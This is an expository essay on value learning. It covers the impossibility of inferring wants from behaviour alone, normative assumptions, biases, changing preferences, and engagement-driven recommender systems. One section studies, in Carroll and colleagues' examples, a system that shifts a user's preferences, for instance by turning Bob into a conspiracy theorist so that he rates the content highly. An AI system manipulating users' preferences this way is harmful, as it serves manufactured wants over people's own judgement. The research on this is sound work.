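The *indifferent* planner from the one-line proof, p_π, ignores rewards and returns π, so it can be paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The *greedy* planner, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It produces π when paired with R_π, the reward function that gives 1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for anything else. The planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it produces π when paired with −R_π.

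| Decomposition | Rested, watch | Rested, bed | Tired, watch | Tired, bed | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Watches if rested, goes to bed if tired, whatever the rewards |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest number |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest number |

All three predict Ana's evenings perfectly. An assistant that adopted the first would think nothing it did could matter to her. If it adopted the second, it would believe she never makes a mistake and would keep her doing exactly what she does now. If it adopted the third, it would believe she makes the worst possible choice every evening, so it would send her to bed when she was rested and keep her up when she was tired.

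### Why simplicity does not rule them out

Occam's razor is the principle that, among explanations that fit the data equally well, the simplest is the best. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A *simplicity prior* gives explanations with shorter programs a higher starting probability. In a common version, each extra bit of length halves the probability.

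A program that can write down the simplest decomposition that fits Ana's policy can also produce the policy, by applying the decomposition's planner to its reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate decompositions. For R_π, for example, the instruction is "give 1 if this is what the policy does, and 0 otherwise". The program for each degenerate decomposition is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest one (Proposition 7 in the paper).

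Proposition 8 concerns the decomposition that a sensible person would give, with Ana's real wants and biases. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two signs cancel. The new decomposition is nearly the same length, but it implies that Ana wants the opposite of everything she actually wants.

Both results depend on the programming language. In a language designed to favour the right answer, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible decomposition, and all the others could need enormous programs. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a *reasonable* language. They list the steps used above, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both, and call a language c-reasonable if building the rival decompositions from any compatible one adds at most c bits. A language is reasonable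 if it has a value of c "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer of an earlier draft complained that this constant could be large. This matters because, if each bit halves the probability, a gap of 10 bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another, which would be enough to choose between Ana's real wants and their opposites. The propositions limit the gap to c bits but don't show that the gap is close to zero.

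Still, it is hard to see why any such gap would favour the correct reading. Many engineers write programs that minimise penalties instead of maximising rewards, and the two kinds are about equally long, so a program's length doesn't show whether its numbers stand for things a person seeks or avoids. A designer who chose a programming language because it made the sensible reading shorter would be building the answer into the method.

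Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity, such as one that penalises programs for running slowly. This would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every available action. The indifferent planner avoids the penalty because it runs the policy only once. The other two also avoid it if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code, find the policy inside, and run it directly.

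Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate decomposition has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a designer could then use the indifferent planner for some states and the greedy one for the rest. Ana would act purely by reflex on rested evenings and pursue a reward for going to bed on tired ones. This isn't a sensible account of her either, and there is no reason to expect the sensible one to be simpler.

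### Is the sensible decomposition complicated?

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate decompositions are among the simplest, but leaves open whether the sensible one is as simple or simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the sensible decomposition is not close to the simplest. They doubt that a proof is available, because it would need a formal definition of "sensible", and that definition would probably solve the whole problem.

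The first argument is that human biases are intricate. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need similar figures for every other bias in every situation.

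The second argument is that people's judgements about what is rational depend on accidents. These judgements vary between cultures, and people within one culture disagree about standard puzzles involving risky choices. Some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can affect what people say about their own values. A decomposition that reflects such judgements seems to contain information about the person who made it, beyond what is in Ana's policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, and nobody has found one.

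The first argument depends on Ana's wants and biases taking more space to write down than her policy does. They might not, because her policy is extremely complicated too. A table of the planets' positions every night for a century is very long, but the shortest program that prints it probably contains the law of gravity. Similarly, the shortest program for Ana's policy might work by combining her real wants with her real biases. If so, every degenerate decomposition would have to contain that program and add a few instructions to it, and the sensible decomposition would be the simplest.

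The second argument only partly answers this objection. If wants and biases are easy to read off the shortest program, describing them adds almost no complexity, however much information they seem to contain. Nobody has found an easy way to read them off, which is some evidence that there isn't one. The same NeurIPS reviewer first called the assumption of extra complexity strong and unjustified, but later found the paper's explanation convincing.

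The conjecture is probably right, mainly because it would be surprising if the most compact description of a human brain were divided into one part for wants and another for planning. But the paper doesn't prove it, which matters because if the conjecture were false, a perfect search for the simplest decomposition could find Ana's real wants. Even then, that decomposition would be only a few bits simpler than one in which she wants the reverse.

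### Same predictions, opposite advice

Scientists tolerate rival explanations that no data can distinguish. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same theorem, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Any experiment that counted against this theory would also count against general relativity. Physicists can ignore it, partly because it is needlessly complicated, and partly because an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites as one who didn't.

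The essay calls two accounts of a person's preferences *prediction-identical* if they predict the same behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why data can't choose between them. For two accounts A and B and any data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If A and B always make the same predictions, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, so after a million evenings the odds between them are still the odds the analyst began with.

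With preferences, unlike physics, the difference matters a great deal to a machine that acts for someone. Suppose an assistant gives probability w to Ana's having the reward function R, and 1 − w to its opposite, −R. The expected reward of an action a is then

wR(a) − (1 − w)R(a) = (2w − 1)R(a)

The best action is the one that scores highest under R if w is above a half, and the one that scores lowest if w is below a half. Observing Ana can't change w, so whoever set the starting odds already determined which of these the assistant chooses.

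The same problem arises in less extreme cases than a person who wants the opposite of everything. Armstrong and Mindermann describe people who buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. On one account, they are rational throughout, and the advertisement gave them a real desire for the product. On another, they never wanted it, and the advertisement overrode their judgement. If both accounts cover behaviour with and without the advertisement, they predict the same purchases. A machine using the first account might show more advertisements, while one using the second would take them down.

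In the discussion under the essay, a commenter compares coffee with heroin. Someone who drinks coffee every morning might prefer not to, so drinking it could be a mistake. But someone who has never tried heroin would probably act as though they wanted it once they had tried it, so a machine could equally conclude that *not* taking heroin is the mistake. Most people would accept that the first conclusion could be right but find the second appalling. As with Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, they judge the two cases differently because of what they think about addiction.

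### Looking inside the brain

The theorems assume that the machine's only information is what a person would do. Different brain mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so studying a person's brain mechanism could provide information that no record of behaviour contains.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, which means matching his bet, and she calls. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her reward function for this hand in the second case is exactly the negative of her reward function in the first.

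Different programs could make Alice call in this hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is below a half. Her action is the same either way, but anyone who could read her program would know whether she wanted to win the money or to please Bob by losing.

But this works only because the programs label their variables, so a reader can see that one quantity is called the probability of winning and that another comes from Bob's behaviour. Neurons have no such labels, so a researcher using a brain scan in the same way would have to decide which activity represents a want, which represents a belief, and which is part of a habit that the person would rather not have. Evidence about mechanisms could exclude many decompositions that behaviour leaves open, including crude ones such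 as a reflex with no wants behind it, but researchers would still need a rule for inferring what the person wants from brain activity.

In practice, a friend could find out what Alice is trying to do without a scan, by watching her play a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work for a human Alice, but they point out that the friend would be relying on many assumptions about how people behave.

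### How people read one another

People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. If Ana's friends hear that she stayed up until two before an important meeting, most will guess that she regrets it. The theorems apply to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that did not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

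These assumptions are easy to overlook because people apply them without effort. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* imagines a superintelligent machine with all the world's video feeds, all of social science and perfect predictions of human behaviour. The machine could still conclude that people are fully rational, and according to the essay, "It would not be wrong." This is right in that the machine would have made no error about the facts of behaviour. It is too strong if it means that no account of a person is better than any other, because advice based on some accounts would horrify that person.

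A designer has to make some assumptions, but may need only a few, and those may not be hard to find. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a person's values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour. For instance, if Ana cares about doing well at work, she has a reason to care about being rested, which gives the machine a slight reason to treat her late nights as slips. This approach could infer a lot from a few starting assumptions, but one of them is that people's values are rationally connected, which Ana's evenings alone could not have established.

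Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful too. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, but see a large space between the two. They call an experiment that starts from noisy rationality and lets the planner adapt to the data "a promising first try". They aim to find the smallest set of normative assumptions from which a machine could learn the rest.

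## Which choices must a designer make?

A machine can't use a normative assumption like "people sometimes give in to temptation" as it stands. To build a working meta-rule, a designer has to decide which acts count as evidence, how people plan, what they believe, what their preferences are about, which of a person's wants count when they change over time, and what the machine should do when there is no clear answer. Each decision can change the preferences inferred from the same behaviour.

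### Which acts count, and what else the person could have done

A streaming service could learn about Ana from what she watches, what she rates highly or what she complains about, and these might suggest different preferences. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found such differences on X, formerly Twitter. They labelled the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the values that users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the values in the same order, and −1 that the orders were reversed. Among Democrats, the average correlation was 0.41 for posts they reposted and 0.25 for posts they liked, but −0.07 for posts they replied to. Among Republicans, the figures were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. The sample was small, with 961 labelled acts from 149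 people. Still, people often reply to a post because they object to it, so a meta-rule that treats replies as approval could infer the opposite of what they value.

The designer also has to specify which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and doesn't notice a cheaper, dull-looking pack that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. It would infer nothing from her choice if it knew she had seen only one pack, because noisy rationality gives a single option a probability of 1 whatever it is worth to her.

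Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in a simulation. A simulated person showed a robot the best route they knew across a grid with patches of lava. The robot then inferred how much the person minded lava and delay, using its own list of the routes the person could have shown. The median regret was zero for all five types of error, so a wrong list usually did no harm. But a few extreme cases raised the mean regret for one type to 2.06, compared with 0.23 for the next worst. In these, the person knew only bad routes and picked the least bad, but every other route on the robot's list was better, so the robot concluded that the person preferred a long route through lava.

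They suggest that designers err towards assuming people had many options. This reduces the risk of the worst error, but it won't always help, since assuming too many options is the mistake in the peanut example.

To learn from the data both what people noticed and what they wanted, a designer must assume some limits on what people might have overlooked. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that without such limits, attention alone can explain any set of choices, "rendering preferences irrelevant". For example, Ana may have thought only of the next episode on 80 evenings and only of bed on the other 20. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes an assumption that two economists, Manzini and Mariotti (2014), used to avoid this problem. They assumed that each option has a fixed chance of being noticed, whatever else is on offer. An analyst who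 sees choices from many different menus can then work out both the chances and the person's ranking of the options.

The same problem affects chatbot ratings. A rater who misses an error in a long answer may still care about errors, so *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats ratings as considered judgements filtered through limited attention.

### How the person plans

Someone with a constant discount factor who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow will also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind on day 30.

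Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A *naive* one doesn't expect to change their mind, while a *sophisticated* one does, and plans around it. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 5. The café is five minutes away, and the doughnut shop is three minutes along the same road. If we divide each value by one plus the delay in minutes, the café starts at 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and the doughnut at 5/4 = 1.25, so the naive walker sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 5 and the café, two minutes further on, as 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so the naive walker goes in and has a doughnut. The sophisticated walker takes a six-minute back route instead, which reduces the café to 10/7 ≈ 1.43, still more than the doughnut's 1.25.

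Evans and colleagues tested their model on a record in which someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and takes the long way round to the café once. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their model, which allows for both kinds of hyperbolic discounter, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same record, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The result still suggests that people don't just count visits. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the person choose the café on two earlier trips. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the sophisticated one.

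People also differ in how far ahead they look. Standard IRL assumes that they consider the whole future. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let foresight vary with the situation. Their method trains several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps. Another component learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On new episodes, the method predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. With the weights fixed within each episode, it predicted 62% and 68%, so part of the gain came from letting foresight change during an episode.

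Better assumptions about planning improved the predictions but changed the inferred rewards much less. The rewards had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86 with the standard method's rewards, nearly as close as two training runs of the same method were to each other. Both methods inferred that pedestrians preferred stepping forward to standing still in all ten situations the researchers compared, although participants more often stood still in six of them. This agreement doesn't show that the inferred rewards are right, since both methods could share a mistake.

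A designer must also choose what attitude to risk to assume. Suppose a commuter takes a train that always needs 50 minutes. Driving takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 90 minutes on the fifth, for an average of 42. An analyst who assumes she cares only about average travel time will infer that she likes trains enough to give up eight minutes a day. An analyst who assumes she dislikes risk might infer that she has no fondness for trains and fears being late. If a new road made every drive take 42 minutes, the first analyst would still recommend the train, while the second might recommend driving.

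### What the person believes

De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper, Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. He might want anchovies, or he might want tuna and think the can contains tuna. An assistant that assumes Ben knows what he is buying will order more anchovies. One that allows for false beliefs, and already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, will conclude that he made a mistake.

Sometimes a designer can ask questions in a way that makes false beliefs matter less. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers two people who want a robot to reach the same place and who compare short stretches of its movement. One of them wrongly believes that the robot can walk through walls. This person might like a stretch that ends at a wall with the goal on the other side, while the other person sees a dead end. A robot that ignored this difference in beliefs might infer that the first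 person likes walls. The paper instead assumes that people judge a stretch by the reward along the way plus the reward they expect after it ends. Under this assumption, the robot can learn the right reward function even from someone with false beliefs. It learns faster when both stretches end in the same place, because the expected future reward is then the same for both and cancels out.

Even when a machine has worked out someone's beliefs correctly, its designer must decide whether it should serve the want the person has or the one they would have if they knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, but leaves the question open. The answer seems obvious for Ben, who would be annoyed to open the can and find anchovies. The smoker is harder, because an assistant that acts on the corrected want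 would refuse cigarettes to someone who is asking for them. Telling the smoker the facts would often be the best solution, but the designer still needs a rule for smokers who don't believe the assistant.

### Ends, means and immediate rewards

Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Inverse reinforcement learning might explain this by assigning a positive reward to being vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx objects that Miriam wants the vaccination only as a means of avoiding flu. If flu disappeared, a machine that had inferred the reward would keep booking her appointments. A machine that had inferred her reason would stop, and it could also infer that she would rather not sit next to someone who has flu, even if it had never seen her in that situation.

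To represent reasons of this kind, de Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the total value V of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the outcomes xᵢ that o makes more or less likely. For each of them,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the ones the person believes. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −50 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is (−50 × 0.04) − (−50 × 0.10) = 3. If she rates the pain of the injection at −1, the total value of being vaccinated is 2. For someone who believed they were immune, the impact would be 0 and the total −1, so they would not get vaccinated.

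The aim is to predict values that people have never had a chance to show. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion but would prefer not to have one in the bedroom, and is confident that other people, such as Emmanuel Macron's cousin, feel the same way. People make such predictions easily because a scorpion threatens other things that almost everyone values. Statistical methods can sometimes predict values too, as when Spotify uses the tastes of other listeners to predict which new songs a listener will like. But these methods are less reliable in very personal situations, and de Font-Reaulx argues that they can't work for events that have never happened.

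This is a plausible way to get more out of limited evidence, although de Font-Reaulx proposes the formula without testing it. It depends heavily on the machine judging people's beliefs correctly. A person who believes that the vaccine causes flu will refuse it for the same reason that Miriam accepts it. A machine that misjudged this belief could infer that the person doesn't mind having flu, and then draw wrong conclusions about everything connected with it.

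*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a legal example of why reasons matter. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land, which became a problem when people invented aeroplanes. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The change helped travellers a lot and took little from landowners. A machine that had recorded only a preference for unlimited ownership, without the reasons for it, could not have weighed that gain against the loss.

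Sotala also distinguishes *wanting* something from *liking* it. The two depend on different processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. If Ana feels a strong urge to start the next episode but gets little pleasure from it, a meta-rule based on wanting will favour the episode, and one based on liking may favour bed. Sotala leans towards liking, arguing that wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

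### People who change or are in two minds

A woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget about that and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when those preferences change. The problem is worse when the system can cause the change. An assistant that aims for her eventual satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to help her eat well.

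In another of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at 100. Whether the system should show him the theories depends on whether it goes by his preferences from before or after the change.

| Whose judgement counts | Best policy for the system if Bob starts out uninterested |
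|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Show him conspiracy theories, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Never show them |
| Bob's at the end | Show them, even if it plans only one step ahead |

Using Bob's initial judgement looks best here, but it also has problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the theories and try to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would talk him into writing poetry and keep him at it for the rest of his life.

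Most people would say that the system has manipulated Bob and that his later judgements shouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues point out that this reaction comes from the story. With the same numbers and a different story, the influence can seem welcome, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which judgement to trust.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone's preferences have changed. If Ana watches less each month, she may be losing interest in the series, or she may have always wanted to be rested and is slowly learning how much sleep she needs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for modelling uncertain or biased people assume that a person's policy stays fixed.

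A person can also have conflicting wants at the same time. Sotala mentions drug addicts who want the drug and also want not to want it. He describes an experiment in which children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and knew they would get the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five. A meta-rule that takes every act at face value and assumes the children understood the game would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

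A designer whose system serves many people must also decide how to combine their wants, which raises some of the same problems.

### When there is no clear answer

A meta-rule can return only the most probable preference or several possible preferences with their probabilities. Suppose an assistant has to book lunch for the person who visited the doughnut shop twice and the café once. There is a 0.59 probability that the café is better by 1 unit and a 0.41 probability that doughnuts are better by 3. If the assistant acts on the most probable preference, it books the café. If it weighs both possibilities instead, it calculates the café's expected advantage over doughnuts as 0.59 × 1 − 0.41 × 3 = −0.64, and orders doughnuts.

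Evans and colleagues prefer to keep the range of possible explanations, partly because people do the same. When they asked participants to explain a walker's route in their own words, some said the walker had given in to temptation, and others said the walker liked the second doughnut shop better or hadn't known a nearer one was open.

Doing nothing is another option. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe policy when a person does something that isn't on its list of the person's options, because this proves the list is wrong. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system follow a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. This would protect Bob, but only by stopping the system from doing anything. The same rule could make a tutor or a therapy chatbot useless, since their purpose is to change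 people. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked harmful influence or was too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without solving the problem.

### Recommender systems

Social networks and streaming services have already had to make these choices. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. This amounts to a meta-rule that people want whatever they engage with.

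Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a service to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the considered self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self still carries on after each item with probability p. Each item costs W in lost time, and each item the considered self wants is worth v. On average,

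items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app. Here is what happens to Ana when v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
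| Even harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows double the length of Ana's sessions, but one doubles her benefit and the other removes it. A service that measures only session length can't distinguish between them. If the service keeps making its content harder to stop watching, engagement rises until Ana suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when nothing else about the content changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero.

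The service in this model aims only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from its meta-rule, not from greed. But the conclusion depends on the normative assumption that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. Content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable, so the model doesn't imply that such content is always bad. Personalised recommendations can clearly be useful. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a standard list of bestsellers, although some gained much more than others.

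Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

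The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, time spent and stated wishes gave opposite results.

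Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user said they wanted, and took the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. The drop in partisanship came mainly from including fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Ranking by what users said they wanted therefore gave different results from ranking by their behaviour, but not clearly better ones in every respect. A real service might do better, because the experiment had so few tweets to choose from and the algorithm had picked half of them.

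Epstein and colleagues found a larger gap on X in autumn 2024, using the feeds of 715 American users. Posts from accounts that people chose to follow tended to fit their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote those that went against the users' values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

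Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly to blame. Replies accounted for only 6.8% of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with posts they dislike may therefore see more of them, and argue more. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, but an experiment could do so by changing the weight on replies for only some users.

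## On what grounds can a rule be justified?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine the rule for interpreting it, so a designer has to justify the rule in some other way. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways, most of them without machines in mind. Ana's case helps to compare them. Every morning she sets a timer to turn the television off at ten. Suppose she overrides it on 80 nights out of 100. An assistant that controls the television has to decide whether to allow the override, so it needs a reason to trust one of her choices over the other.

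### Respecting the choices that agree

Economists have traditionally judged what is good for people by what they choose. This gives contradictory answers when someone chooses one thing today and the opposite tomorrow. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep the principle but apply it only where a person's choices agree. They call an option x *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and they count x as better. If the person sometimes chooses each when both are available, their rule doesn't rank the two.

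Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't produce a cyclic ranking, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. Offered all three, the person could never choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But the person has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs of options must sometimes contradict a choice. If another rule ranked x above y where theirs did not, the person must at some point have chosen y when x was available, and that choice would be a mistake under the other rule.

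To apply the rule, an analyst must first decide what counts as the same option. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation, such as the order of items on a menu or the time of the choice, that may affect a choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. They suggest asking whether a feature would still be true if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option, whereas "chosen by Ana at ten o'clock" is an ancillary condition because it stops being true once the assistant chooses for her.

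They treat hunger as part of the option, because it changes what eating is like, and tiredness seems similar. If Ana was exhausted on all 20 of her early nights, her choices don't conflict, because she wants to watch when she is fresh and sleep when she is exhausted. If those nights were like all the others, she has chosen each option over the other, and we can't use the rule to advise her.

It doesn't help us decide about the timer either. Some people would trust Ana's morning choice because she makes it away from temptation. Others would trust her evening choice because they think people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. According to Bernheim and Rangel, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

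Asking Ana which choice to trust is of limited help. If she answers in the morning, her answer is one more choice made at a distance, like setting the timer. An analyst would need a reason to give that answer special authority, and asking Ana for the reason would start the kind of regress that Spizzirri describes.

Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons against following what Ana usually does and ignoring the exceptions. First, nobody knows how to count the choices. Ana overrides the timer on most nights, but if we counted every hour of the day at which she could decide about tonight, she might choose bed far more often. Second, a person may choose best in a rare situation, for example because someone has finally explained the options clearly.

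### When to discard a choice

A rule that so often gives no answer is of limited use to an assistant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call it "rather unhelpful". Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to discard a choice when independent evidence suggests that the person misunderstood the options. They imagine someone who chooses x when a speaker describes the options, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we have good reason to go by the choice of x.

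Bernheim and Rangel give a more serious example of American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, though traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that these visitors want to be hit by a car. On addiction, they cite evidence that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when the user encounters things associated with the drug. They would therefore give more weight to what the user chooses at other times.

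They define a *mistake* as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in sound ones. On this definition, Ana can be wrong about what her options are, but not in choosing between options she understands. Her evening choices are suspect if she expects to feel fine every morning and never does. They are not suspect if she knows exactly how tired she will be and watches anyway, even if she gives tomorrow only half the weight she gave it at breakfast.

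The main advantage of this cautious position is that people who disagree about late nights could still agree about whether Ana predicts her tiredness correctly. Its main disadvantage is that it leaves out most of what people mean by weakness of will. An analyst also has to decide how much misunderstanding makes a choice suspect, since hardly anyone understands their options perfectly.

### Using bets to find mistakes

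In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that economists can learn more than this about people's mistakes. They start with an assumption that almost nobody would dispute, such as that a person wants money equally whether a coin lands heads or tails. They then use bets to find out what the person believes, and compare those beliefs with the facts. If the two differ, they look for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

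Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row. A woman can bet on heads, which gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar if heads comes up, or on tails, which gives her a 45% chance if tails comes up. She bets on tails. She might enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, but much more likely she is making the mistake of thinking tails is due, known as the gambler's fallacy. Knowing this helps an observer work out what else she wants. If she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads after six heads, and the reverse after six tails, she prefers blueberries. An observer who assumed she never made mistakes could not learn from these choices which berry she prefers.

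An observer could also use the method on Ana by asking her each morning to bet a small sum on what she will do that night. If she always bet on bed and always watched, she would clearly be wrong about herself. But she goes to bed on 20 nights out of 100, so her bets would be harder to interpret. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who chooses television over exercise 75% of the time and still bets on exercise. This person may have no false belief, because the bet gives them an extra reason to exercise. Kőszegi and Rabin admit they have not found a way to measure beliefs in such cases.

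A mistake can be obvious even when its cause is unclear. In another of their examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose to do so now. When the time comes, she asks for one. She may have shown *projection bias*, the tendency to underestimate how much one's wants will change when one's circumstances do. If so, her later choice is better for her, because she doesn't know what the pain is like until then. Or she may have lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, in which case her earlier choice is better. The same two explanations are possible for Ana's timer, and they have opposite implications for the override.

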